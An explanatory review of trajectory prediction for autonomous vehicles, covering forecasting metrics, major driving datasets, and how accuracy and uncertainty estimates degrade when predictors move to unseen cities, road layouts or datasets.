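# Motion prediction for self-driving cars in unseen cities and with other sensor setups, and whether uncertainty reveals the shift

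## How motion predictors work and how shift is measured

Motion prediction, also known as trajectory prediction or motion forecasting, is the part of a self-driving car's software that estimates where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. It usually comes after perception, which turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Its forecasts then usually go to the planner, which chooses the car's own path. Because a car takes time to slow down or change lane, the planner has to keep clear of where others will be as well as where they are.

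Most current predictors are neural networks that learn from recorded driving, so what they learn depends on where the recordings were made and which vehicles made them. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) note that companies keep their fleets in a few locations because opening a new one is expensive, so they meet unfamiliar conditions whenever they expand. Safety then depends on how much worse the forecasts become and whether the software gives any usable sign that they have worsened.

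### From tracks and a map to several paths

*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car approaching a junction in a lane whose markings allow both going straight on and turning left. The predictor receives the car's recent track, which is its position sampled several times a second over the past one to five seconds, usually with speed and heading. It also receives the tracks of other road users nearby, since a pedestrian on the crossing may hold the car up. Most predictors also receive a detailed map, which in the Shifts data includes lane directions and priorities, speed limits, crosswalks, road edges and the state of the traffic lights. Predictors don't normally receive camera images.

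These inputs don't determine whether the car will turn, so the predictor outputs several possible paths, called modes, each with a probability. For example, it might give 0.6 to going straight, 0.3 to turning left and 0.1 to stopping at the line.

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, use a typical design. An encoder compresses each road user's track and surroundings into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns that list into K paths. For every time step t on path k the decoder outputs a centre point μ and a spread σ, which together describe a bell curve on the ground. A last step rescales the path weights π so that they add up to one. The probability density that the predictor gives to a future y is then

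p(y) = Σₖ πₖ · Πₜ N(yₜ; μₖₜ, σₖₜ²)

where N is the normal distribution. Training adjusts the network until the futures in the recordings get as high a density as possible. Nobody has to write down the right answers, because the recording runs on and its next few seconds are the answer, a convenience that Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, single out as a reason why machine learning suits this task.

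Because the weights are rescaled to total one, the predictor divides all the probability among its paths in every scene, even one unlike anything in its training data. The 0.6 for "straight on" is therefore relative to the other paths in the set, and all of them may be wrong.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the car turns left. For each path one can take the average distance between the predicted and the actual position over all time steps (the average displacement error, ADE) and the distance at the last step (the final displacement error, FDE). The two commonest metrics keep only the smallest value among the paths:

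minADE = minₖ (1/T) Σₜ ‖yₜ − μₖₜ‖

minFDE = minₖ ‖y_T − μₖ_T‖

If the left-turn path was 1.0 m off on average and ended 2.0 m off, the predictor's scores are 1.0 m and 2.0 m, and the 0.6 probability it gave to going straight does not affect them. This rule is generous. Wilson and colleagues report that BANet, which won the 2022 forecasting contest on their data, had an endpoint error of 1.36 m with six paths allowed and 4.61 m with only one.

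The metric brier-minFDE also accounts for probability. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) defines it as minFDE plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the best path. In the junction scene that gives 2.0 + (1 − 0.3)² = 2.0 + 0.49 = 2.49. If the predictor had given the left turn a probability of 0.9, the score would have been 2.01. The penalty is at most 1, so it matters a good deal when the best path is close and hardly at all when it is ten metres out. BANet scored 1.92, which is 0.56 above its minFDE. A predictor that always gave its best path a probability of about 0.25 would incur the same penalty, so even a contest winner seems to have given a fairly low probability to the path that came closest.

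Weighted ADE multiplies each path's average error by its probability and adds the results. If the straight path was 9.0 m off on average and the stopping path 6.0 m, the junction forecast scores 0.6 × 9.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 6.0 = 6.3 m. This number may matter more than the best case for a planner that has to allow for every path. But as Malinin and colleagues illustrate with a T-junction, the forecast with the lowest expected weighted error can be a path straight ahead, where there is no road.

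If only endpoints are scored, and the left and right turns are equally likely and end 20 m apart, a predictor that outputs both endpoints correctly, with probability 0.5 each, scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 m whichever way the car goes. A predictor that outputs only the midpoint also scores 10 m. When real cars scatter a little around the two endpoints, the midpoint scores slightly better.

Negative log-likelihood avoids this. It is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the density that the predictor assigned to the actual future, so lower is better. Malinin and colleagues use a version that fixes every spread at 1 m and subtracts a constant so that the lowest possible value is zero. For the endpoints of the T-junction, the predictor with two correct paths scores −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and the midpoint scores 10²/2 = 50. However, the score grows with the square of the distance, so a few large misses can dominate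 an average over thousands of scenes.

The choice of metric can change which predictor ranks higher. Malinin and colleagues tested two baseline predictors, and one did better on minADE while the other did better on weighted ADE.

### The main datasets

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, about 5.5 hours in all. Expert annotators marked the objects twice a second. Argoverse 2 is far larger and has 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds each (763 hours) from six US cities. Automatic tracking software produced its tracks, and its makers say they contain errors.

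*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, over 570 hours in total, from six US cities. Software produced the tracks after the drives. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, which has 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its tracks were also produced by software after the drives. The Shifts motion dataset, from the Russian company Yandex, has 600,000 scenes of 10 seconds each, or 1,667 hours, from Moscow, Skolkovo, Innopolis, Tel Aviv, Modiin and Ann Arbor. The cars' own perception software produced its tracks during the drives, five times a second.

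Ettinger and colleagues describe two advantages of tracking objects after the recording is made rather than in the moving car. The software can use far more computing power, and it can look at the whole recording, so a clear view of a car eight seconds in helps determine where it was at three seconds. Software in a moving car must finish within a fraction of a second and can use only past data.

Errors in metres are not comparable across datasets because the tasks cover different lengths of time. Predictors get one second of history and must predict the next eight seconds in the Waymo task, compared with five and six seconds in Argoverse 2, and five and five in Shifts. The scenes are also not a representative sample of driving, because the makers of nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo dataset looked for busy or awkward situations, and Yandex favoured scenes on which its own predictor had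 made mistakes.

### What changes when a predictor moves

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) sort shifts in driving into spatial (a vehicle where none should be), behavioural (erratic or illegal driving) and environmental (including new weather and new road layouts). To find out why forecasts get worse, it helps to treat layout and weather as separate categories and add a third for the sensor setup, which covers the sensors and the tracking, labelling and mapping that produce a predictor's inputs.

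Road layout is the most visible change. *NuPlan* (2021), an earlier paper on the same dataset, describes busy intersections in Las Vegas with up to eight parallel lanes in each direction, which would be absent from training data collected in a town of two-lane streets. Driving behaviour also differs between cities. The same paper reports that drivers in Boston like to double-park, Pittsburgh has its own order of precedence for left turns, and Singapore drives on the left. The Pittsburgh difference is hard to detect from a predictor's inputs alone, because the map and the tracks before a left turn there may look just like those in another American city even though the likely future differs.

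Weather affects a predictor indirectly, because tracks and maps don't record rain. It can change how people drive and how well the sensors track them. Karnchanachari and colleagues left heavy rain and night driving out of nuPlan because of their effect on tracking. The sensor setup can also change while the place stays the same. For example, a predictor trained on tracks that were refined using later sensor data gets rougher tracks when it runs in a car.

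A move to a new city tends to change several of these together. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on another without further training. This changes nearly everything, including the streets, drivers, sensors, tracking and map format. The test is realistic, but researchers cannot tell from it which change made the predictions worse.

The alternative is to divide a single dataset unevenly. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for this, in which one function describes each scene and a second uses the description to hold back unusual scenes for testing. Data format and recording quality therefore stay the same. They apply the method to about 45,000 Waymo scenes. For road layout, the first function turns each map into a graph, and the second withholds clusters of maps that differ from the rest. For behaviour,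 the first scores how critical the traffic around the self-driving car is, and the second withholds the top 15%. De Vita and colleagues divide the first Argoverse dataset more simply, for example by removing left turns from the training data and then testing with left turns present. Such designs isolate a cause of the shift, but they involve no new sensors, and unusual scenes from one American dataset may not resemble a foreign city.

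### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even an excellent predictor should be uncertain whether a vehicle at the junction will go straight on or turn left. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that more training data would not remove it. Malinin and colleagues give the example of a driver at a T-junction who fails to indicate. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) gives the example of an unusual construction site whose layout was absent from the training data. Recordings from many such sites would reduce this uncertainty.

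The border between the two depends on what the predictor receives. The vehicle tracks in Shifts hold position, velocity, acceleration and orientation, with no indicator lights. For a predictor trained on them, part of the doubt about a turn will remain however many hours Yandex adds, although an engineer could remove it by adding an input. (*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* counts such missing inputs as epistemic. Here the test is whether more data of the same kind would help.)

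A new place should raise only epistemic uncertainty. To estimate this uncertainty, researchers often train an ensemble, which is several models of the same design with different random starting points, and measure how much they disagree. For example, if two models forecast how far along the road a car will be in five seconds, each with a standard deviation of 2 m, the total variance is the average of their variances, 4 m², plus the variance of the two forecasts.

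- On an ordinary road both models forecast 30 m. The total is 4 + 0 = 4, all of it aleatoric.
- At the construction site one forecasts 20 m and the other 40 m. The total is 4 + 100 = 104, nearly all of it disagreement.

The method depends on models disagreeing where they lack data. But models trained on the same recordings may make the same mistakes, in which case the second term, which measures their disagreement, stays small while the error is large.

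Malinin and colleagues therefore ask a predictor to output, along with the paths, a probability for each path and a single uncertainty score for the whole forecast. The rest of this subject is largely about that score and what people want it to detect.

### An unfamiliar scene and a bad forecast

Shift detection means judging whether a scene comes from the training conditions or from new ones, while failure detection is judging whether a particular forecast has a large error. The two can give different results, but they are easy to confuse if you assume that large errors occur in new scenes. Four invented forecasts show the difference.

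| | Forecast close to what happened | Forecast far off |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | A: a car follows its lane in the home city. Error 0.5 m | B: a car in the home city makes a sudden U-turn. Error 4.0 m |
| **Unfamiliar scene** | C: a car follows a straight road in a new city. Error 1.0 m | D: a car crosses a junction of a kind absent from training. Error 2.5 m |

Cells B and C can both occur in practice. Malinin and colleagues observe that a model may stay accurate on some shifted data and do badly on rare cases in data that match its training. Navarro and colleagues found an example of the first. Their simplest predictor, which uses only the target vehicle's past track, had an average endpoint error of 8.04 m on familiar road layouts and 7.68 m on unfamiliar ones, probably because the held-out layouts were mostly long straight corridors. Its share of misses rose slightly, so the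 result depends a little on the metric. The four larger predictors in the same test, which also use the map and the surrounding traffic, all did worse on the unfamiliar layouts.

Each forecast in this example gets two scores. The novelty score measures how much the scene differs from the training data, and is 0.9 for C, 0.8 for D, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for A. The trouble score estimates how large the error is likely to be, and is 0.9 for B, 0.7 for D, 0.4 for C and 0.1 for A.

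Shift detection is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. For shift detection, the positives are C and D and the negatives are A and B, which makes four pairs. The novelty score ranks the positive higher in all four, so its AUROC is 100%. The trouble score does so in only two, because it ranks B above both C and D, so its AUROC is 50%. For failure detection, the positives are the cases with errors above 2 m, B and D, and the negatives are A and C. Here the trouble score gets 100% and the novelty score 50%, so a score can be perfect at one task and no better than chance at the other.

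AUROC requires a yes-or-no label, and for shift that label is often crude. In Shifts, it depends on the city and on whether rain, sleet or snow was falling. A dry, straight road in Ann Arbor counts as shifted even if its tracks and map look like Moscow's, so a detector that rates it as familiar gets a lower AUROC, though that rating may be reasonable.

A retention curve needs no labels and takes the size of the errors into account. It plots the average error against the share of forecasts still in use as forecasts are set aside in order of their scores, most uncertain first. Malinin and colleagues count a forecast that is set aside as having zero error, as though a human had supplied the right answer, and still average over all the cases. The four errors add up to 8.0 m, so both curves start at 2.0 m. B has the highest trouble score, so it is set aside first, which leaves (0.5 + 1.0 + 2.5)/4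 = 1.0 m. D, C and A follow in that order. C has the highest novelty score, but its error was already small, so setting it aside first leaves (0.5 + 4.0 + 2.5)/4 = 1.75 m.

| Share of forecasts kept | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | Area under the curve (R-AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered by trouble score | 2.00 m | 1.00 m | 0.375 m | 0.125 m | 0 m | 0.625 |
| Ordered by novelty score | 2.00 m | 1.75 m | 1.125 m | 0.125 m | 0 m | 1.00 |

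R-AUC is the area under the straight lines joining the points, and lower is better. The trouble score has an R-AUC of 0.625, the lowest possible for any ordering of these four forecasts. Setting them aside in random order would give 1.00 on average, the same as the novelty score.

R-AUC has its own weakness because it mixes the quality of the uncertainty score with the accuracy of the forecasts. A predictor with errors half as large as these and random uncertainty scores would reach an R-AUC of 0.50 and beat the ideal ordering above. A low R-AUC therefore means little without the plain average error. In practice, only high retention matters (the right-hand end of the usual plot and the left-hand end of the table), since no company can hand half its driving to a human. Malinin and colleagues use 95% retention as their working point.

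Researchers disagree on how much to separate the two kinds of detection. Malinin and colleagues treat robustness and uncertainty as halves of one problem and want a score that rises and falls with the error, whatever its cause. Wiederer and colleagues build separate modules for novelty and expected error, and argue that a new scene calls for caution even when the expected error is low. A good reason to agree with them is that the module estimating error is itself a trained model, so its estimates are least reliable in conditions it wasn't trained on.

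Evidence from outside driving supports this. *Shifts* includes a second task, forecasting air temperature in climates absent from training. Malinin and colleagues used it to compare several uncertainty scores from one ensemble. A measure of disagreement between the models distinguished shifted from familiar data with an AUROC of 80%, against 66% for total variance. Total variance did slightly better at separating acceptable forecasts from unacceptable ones, scoring 52.4 against 50.4 on the measure they used.

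## Accuracy loss in unseen cities and on other datasets

The more accuracy a predictor loses in a new place, the more error its uncertainty score has to detect, but ordinary benchmark scores don't measure this loss. *CityGen* (2026) notes that the standard nuScenes protocol puts scenes from both Boston and Singapore into training and testing, so a predictor can do well on it and still do badly in a third city. To measure the loss, researchers have to keep a city or a whole dataset out of training.

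### Changing only the city

Feng and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment of this kind. They used only nuPlan, to avoid picking up differences in recording and annotation between datasets. They took 10,000 samples each from Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore and trained a separate copy of AutoBot, a small neural network with 1.5 million parameters, on each city. Then they tested every copy on all three cities and scored the predictions with brier-minFDE.

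| Training city | Tested on Pittsburgh | Tested on Boston | Tested on Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The models are best compared down a column, where the test scenes stay the same and only the training city changes. Along a row, one model is tested on different scenes, and some cities may be harder to forecast. On Pittsburgh, the local model scores 2.4, Boston's 4.1 and Singapore's 4.9, so the outside models are about 70% and 100% worse. On Boston, Pittsburgh's model is 23% worse than the local model and Singapore's is 59% worse. On Singapore, both American models are between 60% and 70% worse.

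Part of a loss could come from badly assigned probabilities rather than misplaced paths. But the probability penalty can't exceed 1, so at least 0.7 m of the 1.7 gap between the Boston and Pittsburgh models in Pittsburgh is distance. In Boston, the Pittsburgh model is only 0.5 behind the local one. Probabilities alone could explain that gap, so the paths may not have been worse at all. None of the figures includes a spread over repeated training runs, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 are weak evidence.

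The local model may also have an unfair advantage. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) finds that overlap between training and test streets inflates scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark for complete driving systems with scenes from the nuPlan cities. To avoid this, it assigns whole districts of a city either to training or to testing. If some of AutoBot's local test scenes come from junctions that were also in its training data, the 2.4 in Pittsburgh partly reflects familiarity with those junctions. The model would then do worse than 2.4 in a new district of the same city, and the accuracy loss from changing city would be smaller than the columns suggest.

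### Left-hand traffic

Singapore's model has the worst average of the three. Feng and colleagues attribute this to Singapore driving on the left, which is surely part of the reason. *Physically constrained short-term vehicle trajectory forecasting with naive semantic maps* (2020) reports that a predictor sometimes placed a car's path on the wrong side of the road, and attributes the error to training data that mixed left-hand and right-hand traffic.

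But driving side can't explain the Boston model's results. Traffic drives on the right in both Boston and Pittsburgh, yet the Boston model falls further behind the local model in Pittsburgh (by 1.7) than in Singapore (by 1.3). Pittsburgh's unusual precedence for left turns, which Karnchanachari and colleagues list among the features of their data, may be one reason, but this is a guess because Feng and colleagues don't split the cross-city errors by manoeuvre.

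More evidence on the effect of which side of the road cars drive on comes from planners and driving policies, which choose a car's own movements instead of forecasting those of other road users. This evidence is indirect because a policy's early mistakes change the situations it meets later. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained policies to imitate human drivers in one nuPlan city and ran them in a simulation of another. In one Boston scene, a car driven by the policy trained on Singapore drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds.

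Overall, the Boston policy reached its goal in 42% of runs in Singapore. The car left the road in 36% of runs, collided in 4% (a few runs had both), and ran out of time in about 20%. Leaving the road looks like a problem with road shape, although some of the cars that drifted left in the Boston scene also ended up off the road. A policy trained on Singapore data succeeded in only 55% of runs, so most of the Boston policy's failures can't be attributed to the change of city.

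*TerraZero* (2026) gives the strongest evidence that left-hand traffic need not be a barrier. Its policies learn from rewards while driving among copies of themselves, without recordings of human driving. A policy trained only on American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. *TerraZero* concludes that the policy follows the lanes in the map rather than keeping to a fixed side of the road.

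This suggests why imitation can fail in a new city. In recordings from cities where traffic drives on the right, "keep to the right" and "follow the direction of the lane" fit the data equally well, so training does not favour the lane rule, which would also work in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. A predictor with a map has the lane directions it needs, but may have learned to predict without them.

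*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) suggests the opposite on both points. After further training in one nuPlan city, a planner kept nearly all of its improvement in other American cities, including Pittsburgh and Boston, but only some of it in Singapore. However, the planner had already been trained on nuPlan, so the experiment measures how well a late adjustment transfers, which should be easier than transferring everything learned from one city.

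A single error figure for Singapore would also hide a good deal of variation between neighbourhoods. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a camera-based driving system trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes. Its planned path was off by 0.61 m in Boston, 1.06 m in the Singapore district of One-North, 1.08 m in Queenstown and 1.32 m in Holland Village. Without a Singapore-trained system for comparison, it's unclear how much of the increase comes from harder streets. The cameras are also affected by changes in appearance that a motion predictor doesn't face.

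### Changing the whole dataset

Gilles (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction*, ran an early cross-dataset test. Feng and colleagues made the fullest comparison on the main car datasets. They first converted nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo to one format with two seconds of history and six of future, limited the tracks to features available in all three, and resampled the maps to one point every half metre. These steps could not remove differences in tracking and annotation.

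Three networks were trained on vehicle tracks. MTR, which won Waymo's 2022 forecasting contest, has 60 million parameters, Wayformer has 16.5 million and AutoBot has 1.5 million. The table gives brier-minFDE, grouped by test data.

| Test data | Training data | MTR | Wayformer | AutoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **nuScenes** | nuScenes | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| | Argoverse 2 | 3.72 | 3.69 | 4.35 |
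| | Waymo | 3.10 | 3.12 | 3.73 |
| | All three | 2.27 | 2.32 | 3.07 |
| **Argoverse 2** | Argoverse 2 | 2.08 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
| | nuScenes | 4.50 | 4.68 | 4.48 |
| | Waymo | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.23 |
| | All three | 1.99 | 2.12 | 2.54 |
| **Waymo** | Waymo | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.47 |
| | nuScenes | 7.38 | 7.16 | 6.89 |
| | Argoverse 2 | 4.68 | 4.80 | 4.43 |
| | All three | 2.13 | 2.09 | 2.47 |

Every network does worse on a dataset it wasn't trained on, but how much worse varies widely. On nuScenes, a Wayformer trained on Waymo does 2% worse than one trained on nuScenes. On Waymo, an MTR trained on nuScenes has about three and a half times the score of one trained on Waymo, where a higher score is worse.

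Most of that large loss comes from MTR's endpoint error on Waymo, which is 1.78 m when the model is trained on Waymo and 6.72 m when it is trained on nuScenes. This increase accounts for 4.94 of the 5.25 difference. The share of forecasts whose best path ends more than 2 m from the truth rises from 22% to 71%. The probabilities also get worse. The penalty for giving the best path a low probability rises from 0.35 to 0.66, as it would if that probability fell from about 0.4 to 0.2.

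AutoBot scores worst of the three networks when they are trained and tested on the same dataset. But it scores best in all four transfers to Argoverse 2 or Waymo, and worst in the transfers to nuScenes. So how networks rank on the dataset they were trained on is a poor guide to which will do best on another.

Pedestrian forecasts lose less accuracy than vehicle forecasts when a model is tested on another dataset. On Waymo's pedestrians, AutoBot scores 2.40 when trained on Argoverse 2, which is 25% worse than the 1.92 it scores when trained on Waymo. For vehicles, the same change in training data makes the score 79% worse. Perhaps pedestrians' movement depends less on lane layout.

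### Why transfer is lopsided

MTR loses far more accuracy when moved from nuScenes to Waymo than from Waymo to nuScenes. It scores 3.10 on nuScenes when trained on Waymo, 8% worse than the 2.86 it scores when trained on nuScenes. On Waymo, it scores 7.38 when trained on nuScenes, compared with 2.13 when trained on Waymo.

Dataset size is one reason the Waymo-trained model is only 8% behind the local nuScenes model. Waymo provides 1.8 million training trajectories in this experiment and nuScenes 32,000, which helps the Waymo-trained model and makes the local model a weak baseline. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on all three datasets together, it scored 2.27 on nuScenes. The Waymo-trained model is 37% behind that score, so the 8% gap understates how far its accuracy falls short.

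To take size out of the comparison, they repeated the experiment with AutoBot and 30,000 samples from each dataset.

| Training data (30,000 samples each) | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.38 | 4.48 | 6.88 |
| Argoverse 2 | 4.67 | 2.90 | 5.07 |
| Waymo | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 |

With the full datasets, AutoBot lost 11% going from Waymo to nuScenes and 179% going the other way. With equal sample sizes, it lost 31% and 114%. The gap is narrower but still wide, so dataset size explains only part of it. The better of the two outside models in each column is also unchanged.

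Feng and colleagues attribute the rest to variety. Between 54% and 68% of the trajectories in each dataset go straight, but Waymo has about twice the share of left and right turns that the others have. They also measured how hard each trajectory is to predict by extrapolating its past motion with a Kalman filter and recording how far the predicted endpoint was from the true one. A car that brakes and turns gets a higher value than one that holds its speed and direction. In Waymo, 24% of trajectories have a value below 10, compared with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2.

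This is plausible, but three datasets are limited evidence for it. Argoverse 2 has a slightly larger share of easy trajectories than nuScenes yet transfers better to Waymo, so the share of easy cases can't be the whole explanation. The datasets also differ in sensors, tracking and cities, any of which might also affect transfer.

The pooled training gives some further support. On nuScenes, the largest gains came on manoeuvres that are rare in that dataset. Pooling cut MTR's score for right U-turns from 8.13 to 2.98 and for left turns from 4.85 to 2.82, but for straight driving only from 2.58 to 2.31. Predictions for stationary cars got slightly worse, from 2.15 to 2.23, although Feng and colleagues write that every type improved. By Kalman difficulty, the middle band improved from 4.52 to 2.97, but the hardest only from 4.25 to 4.20. Pooling increases both the size and the variety of the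 training data, so these figures can't separate their effects.

Pooling put MTR first on the public nuScenes leaderboard, with a minADE over five paths of 0.96 m, compared with 1.02 m for the next-best method. AutoBot improved on nuScenes but got slightly worse on Argoverse 2, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its small number of parameters. They also found that AutoBot's average error fell steadily as they raised the share of the pooled data used for training from 20% to 100%. These results are good evidence for collecting more data, but because every test used a dataset from the pool, they provide little evidence about accuracy in a place that none of the data came from.

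### Estimating transfer before training a predictor

If coverage matters, it should be possible to estimate how well a predictor trained on one dataset will work on another by comparing the two datasets directly. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, tried this on 24 datasets. These include nuScenes, Waymo and both Argoverse datasets, as well as drone footage of German motorways, German roundabouts and Chinese junctions, and fixed-camera footage of pedestrians.

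They first trained one network on all the datasets together. Its encoder turns each road user's past track, its neighbours and the map (where there is one) into 32 numbers, called an embedding. During training, two decoders learn to reconstruct the past and predict the future from the embedding, which trains the encoder to keep information useful for forecasting. The decoders are not needed after training.

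Next they summarised each dataset as a 32-dimensional bell curve. Its centre is the average embedding, and its spread combines variation between scenes with variation among road users within a scene. They then compared the bell curves using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another.

The KL divergence has a direction, which is why it suits this problem. For two one-dimensional bell curves P and Q it is

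D(P‖Q) = ln(σ_Q/σ_P) + (σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²)/(2σ_Q²) − ½

where μ is the centre and σ the spread. Suppose that both curves have the same centre, but the spread is 1 for a narrow dataset and 5 for a broad one. Then D(narrow‖broad) is 1.1, because the broad dataset covers nearly everything in the narrow one. D(broad‖narrow) is 10.4, because much of the broad dataset lies where the narrow one has almost nothing.

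To compare datasets, Westny and colleagues calculate the divergence D(test‖training), which is low when the training data cover the test data well. It is 358 with Waymo as the training set and nuScenes as the test set, and 36,602 with the two swapped. In their embedding, nuScenes occupies a small region inside the area that the larger car datasets cover. The asymmetry matches the lopsided results of Feng and colleagues, and Westny and colleagues note that Gilles had found the same kind.

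To check the measure, they trained the predictor QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, which gives 552 pairs. They cut QCNet from 7.66 to 1.35 million parameters to make this feasible, and measured error as minADE with six predicted paths over three seconds. The correlation between the pairs' rankings by divergence and by error was 0.811, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

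A simpler method, using only the ratio of average speeds in the two datasets, gives 0.624. Speed does so well partly because vehicles in fast traffic travel farther, so a predictor trained on slow traffic can make larger errors there. Three other measures of distance between the embeddings, none of which has a direction, reached between 0.41 and 0.48. Direction therefore seems to matter, although the measures also differ in other ways.

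The correlation of 0.811 is probably a little high. Westny and colleagues chose the settings for estimating the bell curves partly based on this correlation, and embeddings of other sizes gave correlations between 0.736 and 0.781. The 552 pairs also come from only 24 trained predictors, so they are far from independent. Many pairs are also easy to rank. For example, few people would expect a model trained on pedestrians outside a Swiss university to forecast motorway traffic well. Such pairs can account for much of a measure's correlation even if it can't distinguish two similar cities.

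In a more practical test, Westny and colleagues checked whether the measure could be used to pick good training data. For each dataset, they compared the source with the lowest divergence to the source that worked best.

| Rule for choosing the training dataset | Choice among the best three | Average excess error over the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest KL divergence | 83.3% | 21.0% |
| Closest average speed | 37.5% | 69.5% |
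| Largest dataset | 20.8% | 243.2% |
| Random | 13.2% | 667.4% |

Choosing the largest dataset as the source works badly because the datasets differ so much. Large amounts of city driving data don't help much with motorways, and Westny and colleagues found that transfer from city to motorway was harder than the reverse. Waymo was a good source for many targets but a difficult target itself. Only the first Argoverse dataset and Lyft's came reasonably close to it.

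They also studied fine-tuning, which is further training on the new dataset. With Argoverse as the target, sources with a lower divergence generally gave better results after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can make a predictor less accurate on its original data. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a Waymo-trained AutoBot on Argoverse 2, its score improved by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 and worsened by 0.52 on Waymo. Across 20 pairs, Westny and colleagues found a correlation of 0.729 between divergence and this loss of accuracy, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.91.

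A company that has recorded some traffic in a new city could embed those tracks, compare them with the datasets it owns and choose what to train a predictor on. The embedding doesn't need to have been trained on the new recordings. When Westny and colleagues trained a second embedding without Waymo and two German datasets, it still placed Waymo near Argoverse and the German datasets near similar recordings.

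The measure doesn't give an expected error in metres, and a particular value has no fixed meaning. The divergence of Waymo from nuScenes was 36,602 in the first embedding and 968 in the second, while that of nuScenes from Waymo was 358 in the first and 134 in the second. The order stayed the same, but a threshold set in one embedding can't be used in another. A company could learn that Waymo is a better starting point than nuScenes, but not whether it is good enough to drive on.

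The encoder uses only past tracks and the map, so a local habit that shows up in neither, like Pittsburgh's left turns, doesn't increase the divergence even if it causes large forecasting errors. A low divergence means that the inputs look familiar, but the outcomes may still differ.

### Withholding road layouts within one dataset

The cross-dataset tests and the divergence can't show how much of the loss comes from the roads themselves. Navarro and colleagues came closer to measuring this by withholding unusual Waymo layouts from training. As a control, they also split the same scenes at random. The table shows brier-minFDE for the withheld layouts, and its last column shows the change under the random split.

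| Predictor | Parameters | Familiar layouts | Withheld layouts | Change | Change under random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (own track only) | 0.6 million | 8.41 | 8.05 | −4.2% | +1.2% |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 3.22 | 4.15 | +28.7% | −0.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 million | 4.34 | 5.06 | +16.7% | +0.9% |
| Wayformer | 15.1 million | 3.20 | 3.45 | +7.9% | +0.5% |
| MTR (reduced) | 27.2 million | 3.77 | 4.05 | +7.3% | +0.0% |

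The average change is 11.3% for withheld layouts and 0.4% for the random split. The cars, sensors and labelling are the same throughout, so a new layout alone makes forecasts worse.

Nobody trained a predictor on the withheld layouts, so each row of the city table compares scores on different test scenes, which may differ in difficulty. The naive predictor's score is a rough measure of how hard the motion is to extrapolate. It improved slightly on the withheld scenes, which suggests that they were easier, so the true accuracy loss of the four larger networks may be somewhat bigger than the table shows.

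The accuracy loss shrinks as the networks get larger, but this pattern does not hold generally, since the small AutoBot did best on Argoverse 2 and Waymo in the cross-dataset tests. The Waymo split results also come from only one training run per network. Both splits divide the same scenes, yet the naive predictor scored above 11 under the random split and about 8 here, so scores from separate runs can evidently differ by more than most of the losses in the table. Comparing familiar and withheld layouts within one run is safer than comparing across runs.

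In *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023) built a similar test from the first Argoverse dataset. They described each scene by 21 features, such as the lane's turning angle, compressed these to two numbers and grouped the scenes into ten clusters. They used seven clusters for training and for familiar test scenes, and kept the other three, with 66,412 scenes, for testing on unfamiliar ones. The predictors forecast three seconds ahead from two seconds of history.

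| Predictor | minFDE, familiar clusters | minFDE, withheld clusters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with map | 1.39 m | 3.75 m | +170% |
| LSTM with map | 4.42 m | 4.73 m | +7% |
| WIMP | 1.12 m | 1.25 m | +12% |
| LaneGCN | 1.10 m | 1.16 m | +5% |
| HiVT | 1.21 m | 1.38 m | +15% |

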